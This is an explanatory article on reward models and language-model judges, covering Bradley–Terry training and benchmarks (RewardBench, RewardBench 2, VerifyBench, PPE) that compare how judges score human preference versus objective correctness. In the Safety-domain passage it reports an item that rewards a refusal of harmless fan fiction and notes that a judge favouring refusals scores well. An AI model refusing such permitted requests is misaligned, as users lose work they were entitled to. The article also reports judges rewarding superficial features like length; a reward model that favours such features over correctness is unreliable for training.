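# Preference and correctness in reward models: can one judge assess both?

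## What is a reward model asked to judge?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks the answers a language model gives to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train the language model to favor high-scoring kinds of answer, or to pick one of several answers it has already produced. The technique grew out of research on human preferences, first with simulated robots and Atari games and later with text summaries. Reward models still usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers.

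Developers often want a reward model's score to indicate whether an answer is correct, as well as how much people will like it. For example, they treat a high score on an answer to a physics problem or a question about a drug as a sign that the answer is right. The answers people like are often correct, but people may also like a fluent answer that is false or dislike a correct one that is unreadable. Whether a single judge (any learned model that evaluates answers) can assess both preference and correctness depends first on what it learns from.

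### What the scores are for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of reward models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. People wrote example answers for a language model to imitate and then ranked samples of its output, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trained the language model, called the policy in this role, to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

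Preference optimisation needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a policy can learn directly from the same human choices, through a loss that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. There is still an implicit reward model, because an answer can be scored by the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy.

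Best-of-N sampling does not change the policy's weights. The policy generates N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects which answer is returned. This fits the argument in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) that a reward model need only preserve the correct ranking of answers.

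### From comparisons to a score

It is often easier to get people to compare two answers than to get experts to write good ones, so the training data usually consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

To turn such choices into scores, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers A to B at

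P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A score gap of 1 therefore means a predicted 73% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 means 50%. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is about 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs. Where people disagree, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores corresponds to the share of people who chose each answer. If 73 labellers in 100 choose A, the best gap is about 1 in A's favour.

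This loss doesn't record why a labeller chose an answer. Suppose two pairs of answers each split 100 labellers 73 to 27. In the first pair, both answers are good jokes, and the 27 have a different sense of humour. In the second, one answer contains an arithmetic error that the 27 missed. The ideal gap is 1 for both pairs. A reward model may still detect the error, since errors leave traces in the text and the model sees many pairs, but the loss gives it no separate credit for doing so.

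The instructions to labellers can change what "chosen" means without changing the formula. When criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers prioritise helpfulness to the user in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because these mattered most to the researchers. The reward model learned only from the labels that put helpfulness first.

The labels don't have to come from people either. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists automatic checks against a known truth and the judgments of other language models as further sources of rankings. If a developer labels programs that pass their tests "chosen" and programs that fail them "rejected", the same formula and loss produce a score for correctness. The training data therefore determines whether the model learns to judge preference or correctness.

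The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the answers their labellers had written averaged 0. A raw score thus has no built-in threshold above which an answer counts as correct, and one of two wrong answers will normally still score higher than the other. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should, with high probability, prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this assumption as violated in practice. Transitivity could fail if A is the most accurate answer, B the clearest and C the shortest, and a person weighs a different quality in each comparison. *Lecture 8* of RLHF Book, an online textbook on the method, describes such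 preferences as "multidimensional, squashed into one number".

### Four kinds of judge

The term "reward model" covers several designs, and two neighbouring tools do much the same work.

| | Input | Output | Trained on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scalar reward model | A prompt and one answer | One number | Response pairs, most often from human choices |
| Generative reward model | A prompt and one or more answers | A written evaluation, then a score or verdict | Response pairs, or evaluations written by a stronger model |
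| Prompted language-model judge | A prompt, one or more answers, and instructions for judging | A verdict or score, often after written reasoning | General language-model training; nothing specific to judging |
| Verifier | An answer, with a test, known result or source where one exists | Usually pass or fail | Nothing, if it is a program; answers labelled right or wrong, if it is a trained model |

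To build a scalar reward model, developers take a language model and replace the layers that would produce the next word with a linear layer that produces a single number (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, 2024). The model reads the prompt and the answer in one pass and generates no text, so it takes little compute to run, but its scores are hard to examine. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the opacity of the single number among the main weaknesses of the design.

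A generative reward model keeps the ability to write and writes a critique before giving its verdict. Developers first got these critiques by prompting alone. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), they then moved to fine-tuning on examples and to preference optimisation, and more recently to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a check against a known answer. For a judge, that answer can be the label on a response pair. If the label was a human vote, the reward is verifiable in the sense that a program can compute it, but the judge is still learning preference.

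The prompted judge is an ordinary language model given instructions. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of answer pairs in which one is right and the other wrong. The paper tests one prompt that asks only for the preferred response and another that has the model write its own reference answer before it analyses the two candidates. It runs each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite order, because such judges can change their verdict with the order.

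Verifiers range from unit tests for code to models trained to classify solutions. Malik and colleagues used small programs to check constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". But Tan and colleagues found that an automatic checker had marked some correct answers wrong because of minor formatting issues, and they used a language model to catch those cases.

The form of a judge's output does not determine whether it assesses preference or correctness. A developer can train a scalar reward model on right and wrong solutions, or prompt a language model to say which of two limericks is funnier. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) includes both scalar and generative reward models for mathematics and for general use. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines a reward model by its fit with human preferences and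 a language-model judge by its yes-or-no verdict on correctness, which is a fair description of how people often use them.

### Preference and correctness

Subjective preference is which answer people choose when no answer is wrong, or when the choice depends on tone, style, clarity or taste. Objective correctness is whether an answer meets a standard that does not depend on the rater, such as passing a test, matching a known result or agreeing with a source.

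Suppose a user asks for a short poem about rain. One answer rhymes and the other does not. Readers will have favourites, and a survey of enough readers might show that two thirds of them like the rhyme, but the remaining third have not made an error. There is nothing for a verifier to check. (If the user had asked for a sonnet, there would be: a program can count to fourteen.)

Suppose the user asks for 17 × 24. The answer is 408, and 398 is wrong however many people vote for it. If both candidate answers give 408, both are correct, and any choice between them concerns presentation. A question can also have more than one correct answer. Malik and colleagues use the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and countless incorrect ones. A good judge of correctness should score "green" above "brown" and about the same as "red".

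The third user has a letter from a clinic reporting an HbA1c of 6.1%, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, and asks for an explanation that a worried patient can follow. That figure falls in the range doctors usually call prediabetes. One answer explains this accurately but in technical language. The other is warm and clear but wrongly tells the patient that the result is normal. The objective standard favors the first answer, while the subjective standard favors the second. A judge that gives each answer a single score has to weigh these standards against each other, and the score doesn't show how it did so.

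Most real requests are of this mixed kind, though the InstructGPT work supports this only indirectly. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers sort prompts that customers had submitted. About 57% were open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% were classification or question answering. These categories describe the form of a request, not whether it involves facts. But an advertisement has to be truthful as well as attractive, a summary has to match its source and still read well, someone who asks for working code usually wants to be able to read it, and even the answer to a factual question can be explained well or badly. Pure cases like the poem and the sum look like the exceptions. The figures predate ChatGPT, and the kinds of requests people make have surely changed since then, though it is hard to think of a change that would make fewer of them mixed.

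Correctness is also different from ease of checking. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) separates tasks into easy-to-verify, hard-to-verify and non-verifiable. A hard-to-verify task can still have a right answer even if no simple program can recognise it, for instance because the same mathematical object can be written in many equivalent forms. For non-verifiable tasks, the researchers had their judge compare answers in pairs, on the grounds that these tasks benefit from relative judgments.

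### Which standard should come first?

If both standards apply to the same answer, a judge needs some rule for combining them. Tan and colleagues propose that a judge should check, in strict order, whether a response follows the instruction, whether it is factually and logically correct, and whether its style suits human preferences. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The response "1+1=2" is true, but it should lose to "Barcelona", which attempts to answer the question. "Madrid" should beat "Barcelona" because it is correct, and style should matter only between two responses that both say Madrid.

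Part of their case for the order is that people who would endorse it on reflection can still produce labels that violate it. On hard problems, human evaluators may accidentally let style override correctness by favouring the response that is longer or seems more plausible.

The order is a claim about how judges ought to weigh answers, so no experiment could show it to be true. It is a sensible default for exam questions and code but less obviously right elsewhere. A parent explaining to a four-year-old why the sky is blue may reasonably put clarity ahead of accuracy, and prefer a simple account that is slightly wrong to an exact one about the scattering of light. The first step is also open to dispute. Someone who asks for dosage instructions in under 100 words would do better with 110 correct words than with 95 that get the dose wrong. Even in the Spanish example, a traveller might act on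 "Barcelona", whereas "1+1=2" would mislead nobody.

Under a strict order that puts correctness above style, no amount of style can make up for an error. A single score can represent this only if an error always lowers the score by more than style can raise it. The Bradley–Terry loss does not enforce such a margin, so a reward model will learn it only to the extent that the choices in its training data already follow the order.

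## How do benchmarks separate preference from correctness?

A benchmark for reward models consists of prompts and answers, with a label that marks the better answer to each prompt. A judge scores the answers, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which it gives the labelled answer the top score. Whether this accuracy reflects preference or correctness depends on where the labels come from. Human votes measure preference. Labels for correctness usually come from programs that check answers, from agreement between language models, or from deliberately spoiling good answers. All of these sources produce some wrong labels, and the kinds of error tend to differ between sources.

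### Where the labels come from

People disagree, which limits how many votes any judge can match. Suppose that on every pair in a test set, 65 out of 100 people prefer the same answer, and the benchmark records one person's vote per pair. Even a judge that always picks the majority's favourite will match only about 65% of the recorded votes. Lambert and colleagues put this limit, called the agreement ceiling, between 60% and 70% for older preference test sets from Anthropic and OpenAI. Votes are also a poor guide to correctness, because voters overlook errors.

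A program gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject a right answer because of its formatting, as Tan and colleagues found. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared a widely used rule-based checker, math-verify, with human annotators. Math-verify matched their verdicts on 83.6% of numerical answers and 72% of algebraic expressions, but on only 8.6% of answers in words. Half of the answers in each group were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 50%. Math-verify therefore presumably returned no usable verdict on most answers in words. Programs can also pass an answer that obeys a rule but is otherwise useless.

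Agreement between language models can indicate correctness on questions that no program can check, but two models that have learned the same falsehood will agree on it. Models also tend to err in the same direction. Yan and colleagues collected answers on which strong models disagreed and found that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers as correct. Two models that share this bias will agree on a wrong verdict more often than two that err independently.

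When a benchmark uses deliberately spoiled answers, its makers know where the errors are, typically because they prompted a model to insert a false statement. But these induced errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Malik and colleagues tried a test of factual accuracy with only natural errors, only induced errors, and a mixture, and reward models found the natural errors hardest. A benchmark of spoiled answers therefore probably overstates how well a judge would catch the errors that models make unprompted.

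### The original RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 with nearly 3,000 response pairs in four main sections. They wanted one answer in each pair to be better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other answer. Because each prompt has two answers, random guessing scores 50% on average.

The Chat section mostly pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, for example GPT-4 Turbo's with Alpaca 7B's. Several reward models scored above 96% on it in 2024. Chat Hard adds trick questions, many of which have a rejected answer that replies fluently to a slightly different instruction. Safety contains harmful requests that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that only sound alarming, for which refusal is the wrong choice. Reasoning has 984 pairs of programs in six languages and 447 pairs of solutions to maths problems. A fifth section,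 Prior Sets, reuses older preference data, much of it from human votes. It counts for half as much as each of the others in the overall score, partly because its labels are noisy.

Scores on Reasoning were soon very high. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which had the highest overall score in Lambert and colleagues' published results, reached 97.3%. By June 2026, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given a written guide to judging, had scored 99.0% on a held-out part of the section (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Rubrics*). Given the pairs in the section, these scores don't show that judges can check difficult work almost perfectly.

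In the code pairs, the rejected program is a copy of the correct one with a bug in it, and the two often differ by only one or two tokens. Finding such a bug takes precision, but it doesn't show that a judge can compare two programs that take different approaches, or follow a long solution whose method is wrong from the start.

The maths pairs have a worse problem. People wrote the chosen solutions, which are reference answers, while a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 wrote the rejected ones. A judge that can tell human from machine writing could get every pair right without reading the mathematics. Lambert and colleagues acknowledged that the format of the Reasoning pairs might contain such misleading cues, and their results suggest that it does. Three reward models scored 4.3%, 8.7% and 10.7% on the maths pairs, whereas a judge that knew no mathematics should score about 50%. To score so low,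 the models must have responded to something that separates almost all the pairs, most likely the style of the solutions. A judge with the opposite preference would score above 90% for the same reason.

Yan and colleagues tested reward models on a separate set of pairs in which language models wrote both the right and the wrong answer. Four general-purpose reward models that had scored between 88% and 94% on RewardBench as a whole scored only 62% to 70% on these pairs. Two reward models specialised in mathematics did worse on RewardBench, at 82% and 76%, but better on these pairs, at 78% and 76%. The overall RewardBench scores don't isolate the Reasoning section, but the comparison shows that a high rank on the benchmark was a poor guide to which judge could recognise a correct answer.

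### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers | Source of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 475 | They contain false statements | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
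| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | They break an added rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | Small programs, then a check by hand |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong result | Most common result among many samples, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for a full or partial refusal | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a check by hand |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different prompt | The way the answers were produced |
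| Ties | 102 | They are plainly incorrect | Written and checked by hand |

About 70% of the prompts come from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers found no overlap between the prompts and twenty widely used tests of language models, so a judge is less likely to have seen the questions in training.

The researchers tried to reduce several of the labelling weaknesses described above. For Factuality, they discarded the items on which GPT-4o and Claude disagreed, around 30% of the total. This removes doubtful labels but probably also many of the hardest questions. Somewhat more than half of the Factuality material contains deliberately created errors. For Math, differences in rounding and units interfered with automatic grading, so people checked every item.

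In Precise Instruction Following, it is unclear whether a poor answer that obeys the rule is better than an excellent one that breaks it. Malik and colleagues avoided this question by taking all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so that they would be of similar quality. They also dropped rules that ruined the writing, such as one that made each word start with the next letter of the alphabet.

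RewardBench 2 excludes from its Safety domain categories where people disagree about what a model should do. According to the paper, every item in the domain compares one refusal or partial refusal with three answers that comply. A judge that simply favoured refusals would do well on these items, whereas the original RewardBench would have penalised it on the 250 harmless requests.

Some wrong labels remain. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which uses a statistical method from educational testing, flagged six items in Safety, the fewest of any domain it reviewed. One prompt is a request for a script for an episode of *Game of Thrones*. The "chosen" answer refuses on copyright grounds, while a rejected answer supplies harmless fan fiction. Another prompt is a request for a Big Mac sauce recipe. The audit found both of the answers it compared reasonable, one detailed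 and the other concise, so this item measures preference in a test meant to measure correctness.

### Scoring the colours of the rainbow

The Ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two tests. Every correct answer must score above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

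The scores below are invented, and they use only three of the seven colours and one wrong answer.

| | Green | Blue | Indigo | Brown | Lowest correct minus brown | Highest correct minus lowest correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Judge B | 5.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Judge C | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.3 | 4.0 |

Judge A passes both tests. Judge C fails the first because it ranks brown above indigo. Judge B would get a perfect score on an ordinary accuracy measure because it ranks every correct colour above brown, but it fails the second test. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its scores imply a 99.8% chance that a person prefers blue to indigo and only a 62% chance that a person prefers indigo to brown. A policy trained on these scores would gain 0.5 points by switching from brown to indigo and another 6 by switching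 from indigo to blue, so training would push it towards saying "blue" much more strongly than towards being correct.

The second test needs numerical scores, so it can't be used on a judge that only names a winner. *VERA* (2026) evaluates judges by the option they select, so it warns that its Ties results are not comparable with the published ones.

### Reading the results by column

The RewardBench 2 score is an unweighted average of six domains, but judges with similar averages can have very different strengths. The first four rows below come from Malik and colleagues, and the last two from Yue and colleagues, who tested on held-out cases and excluded the Ties domain.

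| Judge | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 69.1 | 45.0 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 88.6 | – |
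| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a judging guide (2026) | 84.4 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 96.4 | 92.3 | – |

Skywork's model is a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general language model prompted to act as a judge. Gemini scores 12 points higher than Skywork on Math and 18 points lower on Focus. Among the 21 leading judges that Malik and colleagues list, Gemini has both the highest Math score and the lowest Focus score. Skywork has the higher average, 84.1 to Gemini's 79.5, so someone who used the averages to choose a judge for physics homework would pick the model with the lower Math score.

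Scores in the two columns also depend on different aspects of training. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on two collections of preference data. With data labelled by GPT-4o, the best model scored 74.3% on Factuality and 71.3% on Focus. With a collection from Skywork, it scored 62.9% and 93.7%. Math scores depended much more on the starting model than on the data. Reward models with 7 billion parameters built on Qwen 2.5, which is strong at mathematics, outscored Llama-based models ten times their size.

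In 2025, 14 of the 21 leading judges scored below 50% on Precise Instruction Following. The four answers are of similar quality, so a general sense of good writing doesn't help. The judge has to check something like whether every sentence ends with an emoji, which a short program can do easily.

The newest scores here are higher. The judging guide in the last row is a page of instructions that a language model wrote after studying 100 cases from the domain and their correct answers. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 45.0% to 76.1% on Precise Instruction Following, though only 60 cases remained for testing, so each one changes the score by 1.7 points. Over the five domains without Ties, DeepSeek with its guides averages 86.8%, against 84.7% for Skywork's 2025 model. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from better judgment and how much from familiarity with the benchmark's conventions.

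Some evidence suggests that a judge's scores depend partly on the conventions of each category. Yue and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a guide for Focus, which improved its Focus score. When they tested it on Factuality with the same guide, its accuracy fell from 52% to roughly 41%. Instructions that help a judge find the on-topic answer can evidently make it worse at detecting false statements.

Not every recent judge beats the older ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trained reward models with a new method, and the best averaged 74.4%. An average can also hide a large drop in one domain. *VERA* adapted an 8-billion-parameter judge using other judges' verdicts and human votes from a public chatbot arena. The judge's accuracy improved in every domain except Safety, where it fell from 81.4% to 50.4%.

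DeepSeek with its guide scored 99.0% on the Reasoning section of the old RewardBench but 84.7% on the Math domain of the new version, where a judge must beat three wrong answers at once instead of one. If the material were equally easy, each wrong answer would add at most one percentage point of error, so the score should be at least 97%. The comparison is rough because the old section includes code as well as maths, but most of the drop must come from harder material.

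None of the six columns measures taste. In Focus, the rejected answers are off-topic. For a prompt that asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, they discuss its environmental effects, its effects on international relations and changes in public opinion. A judge could score 98.4% on such items without being able to predict which of two good essays on the actual question readers would enjoy more. The Ties column lowers a judge's score for strongly favouring some correct answers over others. Malik and colleagues designed the benchmark this way to avoid building in the preferences of particular groups. A high RewardBench 2 score is therefore evidence about correctness, safety and relevance, and only indirectly about what people like.

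### Do the scores predict better answers?

Developers care about benchmark scores mainly as a way to predict how a reward model will perform in use. Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict performance in best-of-N sampling, using 113 reward models. A fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated 16 answers to each question from seven existing tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and other skills, and each reward model picked one. The average quality of the picks correlated strongly with the average RewardBench 2 score, at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Factuality was the most predictive domain. Focus and Ties were less predictive, perhaps because the seven tests don't require the skills those domains measure.

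Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the 0.87. Most of the seven tests have checkable answers, so the result is mostly about picking correct answers rather than well-liked ones. The researchers also deliberately chose a weak policy, because stronger policies got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward model's choice hardly mattered.

The results were different when the researchers used 17 reward models to train the same policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests. The table shows five of the runs.

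| Starting point of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

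Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score was the best at picking answers but barely improved the policy in training. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 17 points lower. Among reward models that shared the policy's lineage and were trained on similar prompts, those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 69 gave nearly the same result. The benchmark was useful for identifying terrible reward models, but not for ranking decent ones.

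Two models can share a base model and still count as different lineages here. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training, but that difference was enough for the policy to lose most of the benefit. A mismatch in training prompts, as in the run with Skywork data alone, also hurt, though less.

Malik and colleagues found the same pattern on other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench and both the human-vote and correctness parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations. They don't establish why lineage matters. In a separate experiment, reward models ranked the output of their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models did, which may partly explain it. They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to a model from the same lineage as one's policy, instead of downloading the finished reward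 model.

### One answer and a reference

RLVR rewards a policy for correct answers, so the judge has to decide whether each answer is correct, not just which of several is better. VerifyBench tests this directly by giving the judge a question, a reference answer and one response to mark as correct or incorrect.

Yan and colleagues took questions with reference answers from 41 sources and had 22 language models respond to them. At least two people labelled each candidate response, and a third settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, so guessing scores 50%.

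Language models judged correctness well when they could see the reference answer. Qwen3-32B, released in 2025, gave the right verdict 95.8% of the time with the reference and 78.9% without it. Most other models lost 5 to 19 points. Matching a response to a known answer is evidently much easier than working out whether the response is correct. The mistakes judges made even with a reference often involved equivalent forms. For example, a judge would reject a list of values because they were in a different order, or an algebraic expression because it wasn't simplified.

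VerifyBench-Hard consists of 1,000 responses on which five strong models split three to two. The best judge, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, scored 72.6%, and Qwen3-4B scored 72.4%. Yan and colleagues present this as a drop of about 20 points from the standard set, but the hard set isn't balanced. People judged 709 of the 1,000 responses to be wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. The best scores are barely higher than that, and accuracy alone can't show whether a judge distinguished correct responses from wrong ones or just rejected more responses. Llama 4 Scout scored 48.5%, so it must have accepted many wrong answers.

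A training experiment with only three judges suggests that the standard VerifyBench scores matter in practice. Yan and colleagues generated 64 solutions to each of a set of maths problems, had each judge filter out the solutions it marked wrong, and trained models on the rest. Models trained on solutions filtered by Qwen3-4B, which scored 92.0% on VerifyBench, did better on three maths tests than models trained on solutions filtered by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which scored 73.1%.

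The format does not measure preference. A response that reaches the right value through long, hard-to-follow algebra gets the same label as a clear, correct one. The format also covers only questions with a short reference answer, and Yan and colleagues excluded proofs and open-ended prompts.

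## How do the same models score on human votes and on checkable answers?

RewardBench 2 barely measures human preference, and VerifyBench doesn't measure it at all. To find out whether a judge is better at preference or at correctness, researchers have to test the same judge on both. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) made this possible by introducing a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Half of it consists of human votes, and the other half consists of answers that programs have marked right or wrong.

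### What PPE contains

The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. PPE has 16,038 of these votes. They cover 20 leading models of the time and prompts in more than 121 languages, and a little over half of the prompts are in English. Accuracy on these votes excludes ties. Each pair of answers has a single vote, so PPE doesn't measure how many other people would have chosen differently.

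For the correctness half, Frick and colleagues took prompts from five existing tests, each with its own automatic check. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, MATH has mathematics problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. MBPP-Plus has tasks that require short Python programs, which unit tests check. IFEval has instructions that a program can verify, like the added rules in RewardBench 2. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, and the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B each answered a share of the prompts, 32 times per prompt. The researchers generally dropped a prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its answers were correct, partly to avoid correct answers that were lucky guesses. That left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 answers.

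All 32 answers to a prompt come from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by recognising which model wrote which answer. The models also made the errors without being told to, and Malik and colleagues found such errors harder to detect than planted ones.

PPE tests judges on these answers in two main ways. For pairwise accuracy, Frick and colleagues drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and counted how often the judge favoured the correct one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

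The other test is the best-of-K curve, which shows how often the judge's top pick is correct when it chooses among K answers. Suppose 8 of the 32 answers to a prompt are correct. When K is 1, the judge has no choice to make, so its pick is correct 25% of the time. When K is 4, a random draw includes at least one correct answer about 70% of the time, so a perfect judge scores about 70%, while a judge that picks at random stays at 25%. A judge that favours some feature of the wrong answers falls below 25%. When K is 32, a perfect judge is always correct.

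For a real judge, the curve can rise and then fall. A larger set is more likely to include a correct answer, but also more likely to include a wrong answer that the judge badly overrates. Averaged over the five tests, Athene-RM-70B's picks among GPT-4o-mini's answers were correct 68% of the time at the peak of the curve and 63% of the time with all 32 answers. The peak can never be lower than the final point, so a small drop like this one means little. When InternLM2-7B-Reward chose among Claude 3 Haiku's answers, accuracy fell from 57% to 46%, which is harder to dismiss.

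### Scores on both halves

The table gives accuracies in percent for nine reward models, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a prompted judge, and for a rule that always picks the longer answer.

| Judge | Votes | Correctness (average) | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 62 | 68 | 71 | 55 | 62 | 57 |
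| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61 | 64 | 70 | 57 | 52 | 61 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 60 | 67 | 73 | 55 | 44 | 64 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 63 | 68 | 70 | 57 | 58 | 62 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 61 | 66 | 71 | 57 | 54 | 58 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 56 | 54 | 63 | 53 | 59 | 54 |
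| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 67.3 | 68 | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3 | 59 | 66 | 63 | 56 | 52 | 57 |
| Longer answer wins | 59.8 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 |

The nine reward models have nearly the same average raw accuracy on human votes (61.4%) as on correctness (61.9%). The best of them, Athene-RM-70B, does slightly better on correctness than on votes. These results don't support the common claim that reward models are good at preference and bad at correctness.

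Reward models' accuracy on human votes is only loosely related to their accuracy on checkable answers. Across the nine models, the correlation is 0.73, but this depends on one model that is best at both and one that is worst at both. Among the other seven, the correlation is slightly negative (−0.28). OffsetBias has the second-lowest accuracy on votes and the second-highest on correctness.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two rows show that, with a different prompt, the same language model can judge correctness much better and preference only slightly better. The Arena-Hard prompt has the judge write its own answer before it compares the candidates. Compared with the AlpacaEval prompt, it raised Claude's score by 2 points on votes, 9 points on correctness, and 23 points on MATH.

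The vote scores look less impressive next to the last row, a rule that picks the longer answer. It matches 59.8% of votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models. Some reward models also rely heavily on length. When users preferred the shorter answer, Athene-RM-70B matched their votes 55.8% of the time and Starling-RM-34B, another reward model Frick and colleagues tested, only 39.2% of the time.

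The human votes partly reflect correctness as well as taste, because Arena users also submit maths problems and some of them notice wrong answers. GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard prompt agreed with users on 72.6% of the votes about maths, compared with 67.7% of all votes. This is probably because correctness affects more of the maths votes, and people disagree less about correctness than about style.

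### What a score below chance means

On MBPP-Plus, the length rule, which always picks the longer program, scores 31%, while guessing would score about 50%. The rule scores lower because the program that failed its tests was the longer one in roughly 69% of the pairs. Always picking the shorter program would therefore score about 69%, more than every judge in the table except OffsetBias.

A trained judge can score below chance if it consistently rewards a feature that is more common in wrong answers. Its scores are then negatively correlated with correctness. InternLM2-7B-Reward's 44% fits this pattern, but Nemotron's 49% is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing with at most 2,560 pairs. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so size alone evidently doesn't enable a reward model to recognise working code.

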